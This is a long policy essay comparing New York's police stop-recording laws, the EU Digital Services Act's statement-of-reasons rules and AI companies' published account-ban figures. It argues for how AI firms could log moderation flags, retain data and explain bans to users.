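The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 43* (2024) is the main part of the 2024 reform known as the How Many Stops Act. Every quarter, the police must publish the number of encounters at each of the three levels in each precinct. They must break the totals down by the person's apparent race, gender and age, the reason for the encounter, and whether it began with a radio call, a witness or the officer's own observation. They must also count the encounters that led to a summons, an arrest or the use of force, and those that had started at a lower level.

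Officers don't have to record casual conversations, such as giving a tourist directions. But an officer who asks a man why he is standing outside a closed bank at three in the morning has made a Level 1 encounter, even if she doesn't suspect him of a crime.

| Level | Record before July 2024 | Record since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Label on any video | Count at the end of the shift |
| 2 | Label on the video, with the main person's race and gender; a report if the officer asked to search | Report on each encounter |
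| 3 | Stop report | Stop report |

Putman describes the new entries for Levels 1 and 2 in *NYPD officers begin documenting all investigative stops* and says officers complete the reports on their smartphones.

Supporters wanted the lower levels covered because officers could hide a stop by passing it off as a lower-level encounter. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) argued that abuse was easier to conceal where nobody checked. In 2017, it had withdrawn its support from another police bill after the Council dropped Level 1 at the department's request. In the publication City Limits, a man described being stopped by officers who did not file a report. Without one, he could neither complain about them nor name them in his lawsuit.

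The New York City Council passed the bill on 20 December 2023, and Mayor Eric Adams vetoed it on 19 January 2024. Days before the Council voted again, officers pulled over a Black council member without giving him a reason, and the stop drew national attention to the dispute, according to the Associated Press' *NY City Council votes to override Mayor Eric Adams' veto* (2024). The Council overrode the veto on 30 January by 42 votes to 9.

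### Seconds or minutes

Adams objected mainly to the time that recording encounters would take. In *Mayor Adams Vetoes City Council Bill* (2024), the NYC Mayor's Office predicted slower responses to emergencies and tens of millions of dollars a year in extra overtime. CBS News reported his estimate of three to four minutes for each encounter. Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate and the bill's sponsor, estimated 10 to 20 seconds.

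The two sides seem to have had different forms in mind. In *Get The Facts On The How Many Stops Act* (2024), the NYC Public Advocate's office accused the administration of presenting the existing Level 3 report as if the bill required it for every encounter. The office expected officers to spend 10 to 30 seconds choosing from a menu on a phone, and to record a large group of people in a single entry.

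Officers recorded about 2.7 million encounters in the first year. At ten seconds each, recording them would take 7,500 hours, or about 12 minutes a year for each of the city's 36,000 officers. At four minutes each, it would take 180,000 hours, or five hours per officer. Even then, $20 million in overtime would come to more than $110 an hour, so the mayor's cost estimate looks too high, especially since the police settled on a simple count for Level 1, which makes up nearly all of the encounters.

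An officer can count encounters at the end of a shift with little effort, but the count depends on memory. It also has no separate entry for each encounter, so a reviewer can't compare individual entries with video.

The department opposed less of the law than the mayor's rhetoric suggested. Deputy commissioner Michael Gerber told the Council in December 2024 that the police had opposed the Level 1 requirement, and he promised to comply with the whole law (citymeetings.nyc, *Implementation of the How Many Stops Act*, 2024).

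### What the new counts show

The Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* covers July 2024 to June 2025. The institute is part of the Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organization that had campaigned for the Act.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded encounters | 98% | About 1% | About 1% |
| Begun by an officer without a call or witness | 20% | 91% | 51% |
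| Rate for Black residents compared with white residents | Nearly 3 times | Nearly 18 times | 11 times |

Before the Act, the public had figures for only one recorded encounter in a hundred. *How Many Stops Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), by Communities United for Police Reform, the coalition behind the campaign, gives the example of an officer who asks someone for identification and where they are going. But most Level 1 encounters follow a radio call about a victim or a witness, so most of the other 99 did not involve an officer picking someone out on the street. A commenter on a New York Amsterdam News article, who claimed to be an NYPD officer, objected that answering a noise complaint now counted as Level 1.

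Officers chose nearly all of the people in Level 2 encounters themselves, and the racial gap was even wider than for stops. The comparison uses the resident population, a weak benchmark, so the ratio of 18 does not measure bias. But the benchmark is the same in all three columns, so it cannot explain why the gap is six times as wide at Level 2 as at Level 1. The difference is what one would expect if discretion widens the gap. Only 7 percent of Level 2 encounters in the first six months ended in an arrest, which surprised the researcher Michael Rempel because officers are supposed to have a founded suspicion of crime.

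Some of those encounters were stops that officers had mislabeled. An officer who mislabels a stop this way must now file a Level 2 report, so the city's figures include the encounter, but under the wrong heading, and the person still has no stop report. The Independent Monitor's citywide estimate of the share of stops reported was the same in 2025 as in 2024, so the Act has not yet visibly reduced underreporting, the problem its supporters most wanted to solve.

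Officers may also be counting encounters less carefully. They recorded 1,185,728 in the second half of 2024 and, judging by the first-year total, about 1.5 million in the first half of 2025. The Red Hook Star-Revue's *A year of data reveals continuing racial disparities in NYPD encounters* gives just over 2.4 million for all of 2025, which leaves about 900,000 for the second half. The totals don't show whether officers approached far fewer people or counted less carefully, and Rempel thought it too early to explain the fall.

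The published data is also hard to analyze because the police release separate totals for each precinct, one by race, another by reason, and so on. A researcher can see how many Black people officers approached in East New York and how many encounters there concerned weapons, but not how many of the weapon encounters involved Black people. Fagan could not have compared "Furtive Movements" by race with these figures. Communities United for Police Reform has asked the police to publish a line of data for each encounter instead.

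Such lines would also help resolve a contradiction about force. The Amsterdam News reported that officers used force in 575 Level 1 encounters over six months. The Thurgood Marshall Institute calculated that officers used force in 1.6 percent of encounters at all levels, or nearly 43,000 a year. If both were right, officers would have used force in roughly three out of four Level 2 and Level 3 encounters, which is hard to believe. At least one figure is probably wrong, or the two count different things.

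### The database of people the police let go

A 2001 city law meant to expose racial profiling required the police to report their stops to the Council, with details such as age and race. According to Beja, in *NY law limits NYPD stop-frisk database*, the police also stored names and addresses, which the law did not require, and kept them indefinitely. A memo from the NYCLU also lists Social Security numbers. Officers made about 575,000 stops in 2009. They let roughly nine in ten people go without further legal action, but those people's details stayed in the system.

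Detectives then searched the database for suspects and witnesses. Raymond Kelly, the police commissioner, called it "a great crime-fighting tool" and met Governor David Paterson twice to ask him to veto a bill that would end it. He brought a list of crimes in which the database had supposedly led to an arrest. The list had 178 crimes, including 17 murders, according to a news report on the blog Your Free Press (2010). *Paterson signing bill ending massive stop and frisk database*, another news post from that July, gives 170 cases since 2007 and adds that The New York Times looked at the first 25 and found it "sometimes difficult to determine" how the stop records had been crucial.

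Police also suggested that the database might show whether a suspect had been where he said he was. The columnist Bob Herbert replied that this reasoning left innocent people permanently under suspicion. The NYCLU pointed out that violent crime had plummeted in the 1990s, before the database existed. That shows that the city could become safer without the database, but not that it never helped to catch anyone. Some of Kelly's cases may well have been genuine, but even if all 178 were, the police had recorded about 14,000 stops for each one, counting the 2.5 million stops since 2005.

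Kelly offered to delete the names after a year, but Paterson refused and signed the bill on 16 July 2010. Its sponsor in the state senate was Eric Adams, the former police officer who had told the Commission on Civil Rights that colleagues filed a form for one stop in thirty. In *Civil Liberties Safeguarded* (2010), Adams called the database "an un-American invasion of privacy". Fourteen years later he vetoed the How Many Stops Act. His positions on the two laws are easier to reconcile than they look, because the 2010 law limited what the police knew about the public, while the How Many Stops Act gave people more information about the police.

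The New York State Senate's *Temporary questioning of persons in public places; search for weapons* (2014) reproduces the amendment, which is subdivision 4 of Section 140.50. The amendment applies in cities of at least a million people. If officers stop someone and release them without further legal action, the police may not enter the person's name, address, Social Security number or other identifying information into an electronic database. They may still enter general characteristics such as race and gender.

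This left out people who had received a summons or been arrested and then cleared. Clive Lino was one of them. In April 2009 officers in the Bronx threw him against a wall, handcuffed him, searched his pockets and gave him summonses for spitting and for an open container. A court dismissed both. He and another man sued, and according to the NYCLU, the city later agreed in a settlement to erase, within 90 days, the names and addresses of people whose cases had ended in a dismissal or a fine for a noncriminal violation.

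### Auditing without names

Most of the statistical work on New York's stops, including Fagan's coding and the study of weapon stops by Goel and colleagues, can be done without the names of the people stopped. The database still holds the circumstances of each stop, the person's race and the result. The law also left the officer's identity in the record, so a supervisor can still search for an officer who ticks the same four boxes every night.

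Without names, however, nobody can follow one person through the data. Lino said that officers had stopped him at least 13 times, but his stops would look the same in the file as single stops of 13 different men of his age and race. The difference matters to an auditor because a single stop takes a few minutes, while repeated stops can make it hard for a man to walk through his neighborhood. Officers who keep stopping the same man without finding anything are also ignoring what they should have learned from earlier stops. Researchers also cannot contact the people in the file to ask for their accounts.

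The NYPD still records names. Under its June 2021 procedure, officers leave the person's name, address and date of birth out of the stop report and enter them in their own activity logs, partly to help investigators identify people later. The log is digital, but the procedure also states that the police do not capture these details electronically, and it does not explain the discrepancy. The officer who made the stop prints the log entry, and a desk officer files a photocopy with the stop report in a binder at the precinct. Someone with access to the binder can find out who was stopped in a particular encounter, but finding all of one person's stops this way would mean searching binders across the city.

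To get a copy of a stop report, the person stopped must give the date, time and place of the stop, and the officer's name if he has it. He can apply online, or go to police headquarters for an answer the same day. The NYPD warns that he may not receive a report if the stop led to an arrest, if he gave too little information, or if the encounter was not legally a stop. He can also request body-camera video under the state's Freedom of Information Law.

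These rules work best for someone who noted the details at the time. A business card helps, and officers must usually offer one at Levels 2 and 3, but after an arrest or a summons they need to do so only if the person asks. If the officer wrongly labeled the stop as Level 2, the department may truthfully reply that it has no stop report. The person who most needs the report to challenge what happened then gets nothing, and he cannot tell from the reply whether the officer had no duty to write one or failed to.

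### Which flags should an AI company keep?

An AI company that recorded only bans and referrals would recreate the gap between Level 2 and Level 3. Staff could restrict a user's account, call it a "temporary limit" and avoid writing down their grounds. A log of every flag and its outcome would make this harder, because an auditor could sample the flags logged as leading to no action and check whether the company had restricted those accounts.

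Recording minor encounters should take much less staff time than it did for the police. Software can log each of its flags as a separate entry with the time, the rule and the score, so the company would not have to settle for a daily count. Only the staff who review a flag would need to write anything.

But many flags may lead to nothing, in which case a complete log would mostly list people who had done nothing wrong, such as the novelist who wrote a convincing threat and the nurse who asked about a fatal dose. People would soon make Kelly's argument again. After an attack, investigators would want to search old flags for the attacker's friends or for users who had written similar things, and some of those searches might help. But the novelist would remain a possible suspect because of a flag that staff had already dismissed.

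The company could follow the 2010 law and remove the user's identity from a dismissed flag. An auditor could still count how often each rule misfired and which reviewers dismissed almost every flag. But removing the account name might not hide who the user is, because people often identify themselves in what they write. If the company also removed the text, nobody could later check whether staff had been right to dismiss the flag.

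Losing track of repeats would also do more damage than it does in police data. Fifty flags might come from fifty users or from one novelist whom the software wrongly flags every week, and only the novelist needs a fix specific to her. Several weak flags on one account may also reveal a plan that no single flag would. Kelly's rejected compromise may therefore suit an AI company better than immediate erasure. The company would keep the link between a dismissed flag and the account for a fixed period, long enough to notice repeats and audit a sample, and then delete it. It should set that period in advance, because after an attack there will be strong pressure to keep everything.

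## Europe's rule that online services must state their reasons

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the closest existing law to the proposal for AI companies. It requires services that store content for their users to give reasons whenever they remove a post, make it harder to find, or suspend an account because of what the user posted. The service must send this statement of reasons straight to the user, whereas a person stopped in New York has to ask for a copy of the stop report.

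### What the user must learn

Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the text of Article 17, which lists what each statement must contain. Suppose a video site takes down a chemistry teacher's clip about thermite, a mixture that burns through steel. An adequate statement might read like this:

| Required element | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| The restriction, with its territory and duration where relevant | We have permanently removed your video throughout the EU |
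| The facts relied on, including whether someone reported the content | At 2:10 you give the proportions of the mixture. Nobody reported the video; we found it ourselves |
| Any use of automation | Software flagged the video and an employee decided to remove it |
| The law or contract term, and why it applies | Section 4 of our terms bans instructions for making incendiaries, and the proportions amount to instructions |
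| Ways to contest the decision | You can complain to us, go to an outside dispute body or sue |

A reviewer most needs the explanation of why the rule applies. With it, the teacher can reply that every school textbook prints the same proportions, and a reviewer can check her answer against the video. If the site had cited only "Section 4", she would have had to guess what she had done wrong.

The service must send the statement by the time the restriction starts, so it can't wait for a complaint before working out its reasons. It must also send one when it ranks a post lower in other people's feeds or withholds payments, which makes it harder to avoid the duty by choosing a less visible penalty than a ban. But the list of restrictions does not include warnings, flags that lead to no action, or reports to the police.

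Article 17 has three exceptions. The service does not have to give a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, if an authority ordered it to act against illegal content, or if the content was "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as ads for fake pills that a spammer posts from thousands of accounts.

Everyone else should get reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) that the law sets no benchmark for this, so companies decide how much detail is enough.

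### Complaints and outside reviewers

The other duties apply only to online platforms, the services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. Small companies are exempt. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The platform doesn't have to obey the body's decision, but it pays the body's fees if the user wins. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies have examined over 1,800 disputes with large platforms, including TikTok and Facebook, and decided against the platform in 52 percent of those they resolved. People with strong cases are more likely to pursue them, so platforms probably make mistakes in a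 much smaller share of all their decisions. Unlike the NYPD's supervisors, these reviewers don't work for the organization they are checking.

### Billions of statements

Article 24(5) also requires platforms to send every statement, without personal data, to a public database. The European Commission runs the database and has counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days. At that rate, about five hours of statements would match the number of stop forms the NYPD filed in the eight and a half years that *Floyd* covered. Platforms described 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

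The database contains neither the restricted content nor information on how to contest the decision, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An outsider can therefore read the stated grounds but can't compare them with the post. Statements disappear from the search tool after 180 days and from the public downloads after 18 months.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, two months after the database opened. In 99.8 percent of them, the platform cited its own terms instead of the law. Some platforms named a specific rule, such as TikTok's ban on harassment and bullying, but Facebook cited the same section of its terms every time.

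The account of the facts was usually worse. Platforms had up to 5,000 characters for it, but Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences, "This content was determined to violate terms of use" and the same sentence about an account. In 98.5 percent of its statements, TikTok wrote only that it had acted on its own initiative. Even a New York officer who ticked "Furtive Movements" gave more detail, by claiming that the person had moved. AliExpress was more specific, telling sellers, for example, that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product. It filed hundreds of thousands of statements in those ten days, so a platform can give specific facts even at high volume.

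Statements have not improved much since 2023, when the platforms were new to the system. In 2026, Brandes examined one recent statement from each of 25 platforms, using a language model to grade the text and checking its grades himself. In 18 statements, the platform never explained in its own words why the item broke the rule. On a stricter reading, 24 lacked such an explanation. The exception concerned a browser extension, which the platform had removed because it requested two permissions it did not use.

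One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted that it didn't know the content's date and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would go through. The sample is too small and too concentrated on a single day to give a reliable rate for all platforms. Brandes also read only the public entries, and users may have received fuller explanations. But his examples show that a company can easily fill every required field without giving a reason.

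The database may be partly at fault. Platforms must file each statement under one of seventeen categories, and they most often choose "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues argue that the categories overlap. A marketplace that removes an advertisement for a banned knife could choose the category for unsafe products, but the catch-all would be equally accurate because selling the knife also breaks the marketplace's terms. The official list places "Nudity" and "Age-specific restrictions" under the catch-all, although other categories cover similar material.

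The researchers tested the categories by having GPT-4.1, an AI model, apply them to 447 policy documents from 31 services. The model used the catch-all for 21 percent of its labels, more than any other category, though it faced no legal risk. This is weak evidence, because a human reader who checked a sample agreed with only 12 percent of the catch-all labels. The overlap in the official list is more convincing. The researchers also misread the earlier study's 99.8 percent figure as the share of statements in the catch-all category. It is the share that cited any of the platform's terms, however specific.

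A better list would not fix the vagueness by itself. According to Ranucci and colleagues, *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly half of the platforms studied gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. The database already has optional fields for more detail, but platforms seldom use them.

### Two records that disagree

Platforms also publish regular reports with totals of their moderation decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared these reports with 630 million statements that eight platforms sent to the database about the second half of 2025. The reports followed a new standard format, which made a systematic comparison possible for the first time. This table covers restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for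 breaches of their terms:

| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
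| X | None | 20.9 million |

The number of actions in a platform's report should roughly match the number of statements it sends to the database, as it does for Facebook and Instagram. YouTube reported more than 170 actions for every statement it sent to the database. Snapchat sent about 1.8 million statements about restrictions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, but counted only 2,961 such actions in its report.

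Trujillo and colleagues could not tell which figures were right. Departments within a company may count differently or interpret the same duty differently. The researchers also could not detect restrictions that a platform had left out of both records. Finding those would require an independent record, which body-camera video provided for the NYPD.

Some entries are hard to believe even on their own. X sent about 218,000 statements and labeled almost all of them as concerning synthetic media. It also said it made practically every decision without automation and on the day the content appeared. Half of its statements reached the database more than 30 days after the decision, although the law requires platforms to submit them "without undue delay".

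A regulator can still use these discrepancies, like the NYPD's conflicting totals for 1998, to identify records that need investigation. Nobody could have found them if the companies had published only one set of figures.

### How far the law reaches chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a class of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to minors and elections, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) also lists independent audits and data access for researchers.

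None of these duties requires OpenAI to tell a banned user why it closed the account. Article 17 applies to hosting services, and being a search engine does not make a service a host.

The designation also leaves the status of ordinary chats unclear. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". OpenAI counts 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, excluding people who only chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the risks of the chat function as a system related to search.

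Whether Article 17 covers a ban from ChatGPT therefore depends on whether the chat function counts as hosting. ChatGPT stores conversations that users can return to, as a host would, but people mainly use it to get answers. OpenAI's 2024 report under the Act supports a fairly broad reading, because it included accounts OpenAI had terminated for user content that broke the law or its policies. If Article 17 does apply, OpenAI must give users its reasons, so its general promise that it "may" do so is too weak.

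Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, its chatbot service, fall under the Act, but the overview does not list them. For the services it considers covered, Anthropic describes acting against accounts and working with its outside search provider to block illegal or rule-breaking web addresses. It also says the EU's reporting templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

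Even if Article 17 covers private chats, the rules on complaints, outside dispute bodies and the public database probably do not, because they apply only to platforms that spread users' content to the public. A novelist banned by OpenAI over a private conversation would therefore get a statement of reasons at most. A developer whose custom chatbot OpenAI removed from its public GPT Store would have a better claim to that statement and the other protections.

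### The right to an explanation

European data protection law may help her, because it applies whether or not the service is a host. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, companies can let software alone make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person only in limited circumstances, such as when a contract makes this necessary. The person can then ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

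The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what customers must be told about automated credit ratings in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of which personal data the rating used and how they affected it. Saying how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

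For an automated ban, such an explanation might read, "Without your three messages of 4 May, we would not have closed your account." The novelist would then know which scene led to the ban. But losing a chatbot account may not be serious enough to entitle her to one unless, for example, her livelihood depends on the account. The company could also argue that a person made the decision. That argument is weaker if the person approves nearly everything the software flags, because the same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as the decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

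The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation in Article 86, which Brandes quotes. It lets people affected by certain decisions ask about the role of a high-risk AI system and the main elements of the decision. The law's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not the moderation of user accounts, so this right probably would not help her.

### Teaching abusers what to avoid

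Companies have a legitimate reason to be vague. If a company tells a banned user which message led to the ban, he can open a new account and rephrase the request. Someone with a hundred accounts could use these explanations to learn systematically what the company's software misses. Article 17's exception for spam prevents some of this, but it would not cover a person who keeps trying to get instructions for making a poison.

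A company can explain a ban without explaining its detection system. Article 17 requires it to disclose whether it used automation, but not the score or the words that triggered the flag. Suppose the company writes, "On 4 May you asked how to poison your neighbor, which our rule on violence forbids." A user who meant to do it learns little he did not already know, but if the neighbor was a character in a novel, the user learns exactly what to explain in an appeal. When the company bans someone with many accounts, it could leave out the date and the message but still name the rule.

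The objection is stronger when the suspicion itself must stay secret. If a company has reported a user to the police, a detailed notice might prompt him to destroy evidence. American banking law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported a transaction as suspicious, but requires the bank to keep the report and its supporting documents for five years and make them available to regulators. An AI company could likewise record its reasons without telling the user.

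Fear of helping abusers cannot explain most of the vague statements in the EU's database. Google Shopping's most common reason for a restriction in 2023 was promotional text laid over a product image. A seller told which image broke the rule would most likely just replace it, yet Google Shopping used stock wording to describe the facts in 99.5 percent of its statements.

Outsiders can therefore count the reasons that services give under the law, but can rarely check them. Vetted researchers can ask very large platforms for the underlying data, but Ranucci and colleagues write that this access has not been reliable. An AI company could do better by keeping a fuller internal record and letting an outside auditor read all of it. The company would base the user's notice and any public entry on that record, leaving out only what would help an abuser or identify someone.

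## Millions of account bans and what the published totals show

The EU's database has an entry for each restriction, however uninformative. No similar database covers most bans from AI chatbots, so outsiders have to rely on totals. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table adds earlier figures from Anthropic's February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 reports.

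| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

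The percentages are approximate, because Anthropic rounds its figures and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier half-year.

### Looking for the cause of the jump

Anthropic gives no reason for the increase. A change of definition probably isn't the cause, because the wording has stayed the same since the January 2026 report. That report added violations of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries, whereas the August 2025 report mentioned only violations of the usage policy. The addition might help explain the earlier rise to 1.45 million.

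Fake accounts are a better candidate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude to AI labs in China, where Anthropic does not offer it. The labs use Claude's answers to train their own models. The resellers spread requests across networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts. About 500 networks of that size would produce ten million extra bans, or 25 if each replaced all its accounts twenty times.

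Appeals rose almost as fast as bans, which complicates this explanation. If the extra bans had all been on throwaway accounts that nobody missed, appeals would have stayed near 52,000, or about half a percent of bans. Either Anthropic also banned many more real users, or the people behind the fake accounts appeal too. The second may well be true, since *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude bans on the Chinese site Huxiu, describes a template for English appeal letters that was circulating on a Chinese forum by August 2024.

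袁 also reports a figure from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. In the first nine months of 2026, about 5 to 7 percent of the company's revenue came from customers it later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. That is $1.65 to $2.31 billion out of roughly $33 billion. Resellers also pay for access, so these payments aren't evidence that the customers were honest, but they give Anthropic a financial reason not to ban paying customers carelessly.

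### Between 42,000 mistakes and 1.2 million

Anthropic overturned 0.37 percent of its bans in the first half of 2026. This looks like a very low error rate, but nobody appealed about 96.5 percent of the bans. If those were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number of mistaken bans would be:

11.4 million × (42,000 / 398,000) ≈ 1.2 million

Neither figure measures the true error rate, because users decide whether to appeal. A wrongly banned user has more reason to appeal than a fraudster does, which would make 1.2 million too high. Suppose half the banned accounts were fake and nobody appealed for them. If the other unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the estimate would fall to about 600,000. But a student wrongly banned from a free account may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing.

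Anthropic also reviews its own decisions. Its Safeguards team designs the systems that detect violations and, according to the company's help page, investigates appeals. New York police supervisors reviewed their own department's work too, and they missed most of the unlawful stops that the monitor found. Anthropic's reviewers may be more careful, but no outsider has published a check of their decisions.

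Even the 42,000 overturned bans are not a firm minimum for the number of unjustified bans. The company may give a second chance to a user it was right to ban, or restore an account because the user has supplied new evidence. 袁 describes a user whom Anthropic banned because its system judged him to be under 18. If an adult in that position proves his age, the ban was wrong in fact but may have been reasonable given what the company knew. The same distinction applies to police stops, but a count of overturned bans doesn't separate reasonable mistakes from unreasonable ones.

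The success rate of appeals tripled between the two latest half-years. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or begun banning people for reasons that are easier to disprove, such as their age. The rate also depends on how many appeals were still undecided when Anthropic counted, and Anthropic warns on its help page that replies can be slow. If 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals had been undecided, the success rate among the rest would have been 14 percent.

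Nine in ten appeals failed, which would also happen if nine in ten of the appealed bans were correct. Critics have nonetheless read the same figures as proof of injustice. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, concluded from the failed appeals that appealing was almost pointless and that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent users than miss one guilty one.

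A random sample would answer the question much better. If independent reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans and found 50 wrong, the error rate would probably be between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent. For 11.4 million bans, that means roughly 410,000 to 730,000 mistakes. The reviewers would need to see the evidence behind each ban and count cases with missing evidence separately.

### What the totals leave out

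Anthropic's total does not show the grounds for the bans or the kind of evidence behind them. It also leaves out several figures that would help an outsider interpret the jump.

| Missing figure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Bans for each rule | Whether fraud, location or dangerous requests drove the rise |
| Bans by type of evidence | How many rested on conversations, and how many on payment or identity data |
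| Bans that a person reviewed | How often software decided alone |
| Bans in each country | Whether identity checks affected some countries more than others |
| Free, paid and business accounts | How many people lost something they had paid for |
| Fake or automated accounts | How many real people the bans affected |

Anthropic could probably produce some of these figures without much extra work. Its classifiers are versions of Claude that each detect a particular type of harm, according to Anthropic's EU report. The company should therefore know which type of violation led its software to flag an account, even if a reviewer later found a different one.

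### What banned users learn

OpenAI promises only that it "may" give a user its reasons, and its moderation page warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to action against the user. The warning is a sensible defense against people who flood the company with baseless complaints, but it may also discourage banned users from complaining when they don't know what they supposedly did.

Anthropic's help page lists three general reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. A banned user can log in to file an appeal, delete the account or export data, though the company may limit the export depending on the violation. These options protect some of the user's work, but the user also needs to know what they are accused of to write a useful appeal.

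The notices can be just as general. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) quotes a letter telling a user in Georgia that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" that violated the usage policy, and that Anthropic's team had reviewed them. The letter did not name the violation, and "signals," like "Furtive Movements" on a stop form, could describe almost anything. Letters to users in Russia also cited suspicious signals, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026).

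The statement about human review is also hard to evaluate. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. Spending two minutes on each would have required about 260 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. A large company could afford that, but it could also have one person approve bans on thousands of similar accounts at once. A user cannot tell from the letter which kind of review the account received.

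### Passports and a television

The user in Georgia was one of several people with Russian documents who complained in October 2026. Anthropic had asked them to verify their identity through Persona, an outside service that takes a photo of a document and a scan of the user's face. They gave similar accounts of Anthropic blocking them as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport. One was living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and had paid for his subscription two days earlier.

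Anthropic's published policy restricts access by country, not nationality. The company may have treated the passports as evidence that these users were in Russia. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that a rule against companies tied to unsupported regions dates from 2025, so Anthropic may also have connected the users with Russian employers. Claude is also unavailable in China, but some users with Chinese passports passed the check, so nationality alone may not have decided the outcome.

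Each explanation would call for a different appeal. The man in New Zealand could prove where he lived or who he worked for, but not that he had a different nationality. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them. A day later, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said it used the checks for security and compliance but had not addressed the specific cases.

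OpenAI did respond to a dispute that began the same month. A security researcher who posts as log4j had used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to reverse engineer a Samsung television, which means working out how its software functioned. People do this to repair abandoned devices or remove advertising, but also to find weaknesses they can attack. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed the account for "cyber abuse" on 23 October, two days after the researcher published the work. The account held about $500 in credit.

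Other users said OpenAI had warned or restricted them for similar projects. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, who called the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He said OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. 新智元 reports that the company restored log4j's account on 3 November, after eleven days, and apologized by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The email did not explain the mistake.

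This notice at least named a rule, so the researcher could argue that studying one's own television was not cyber abuse. But it did not identify the request that led to the ban. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the software misread one message, the rule was too broad, or a reviewer misapplied it, and each fault needs a different remedy.

Publicity may also have helped. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, over "suspicious" activity. It restored his account a few hours later, after his post about the suspension had spread widely, according to *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw’s creator from accessing Claude* (2026). Neither case proves that the attention changed the decision, but well-known users can reach a company's engineers in public, while most people can only use the appeal form.

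Some mistakes become known without an appeal. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that a fault had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, but did not say how many or what the fault was. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) dates the incident to 5 June and shows that OpenAI resolved it in under three hours. A company that counted only successful appeals would leave such errors out of its total.

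### What other companies publish

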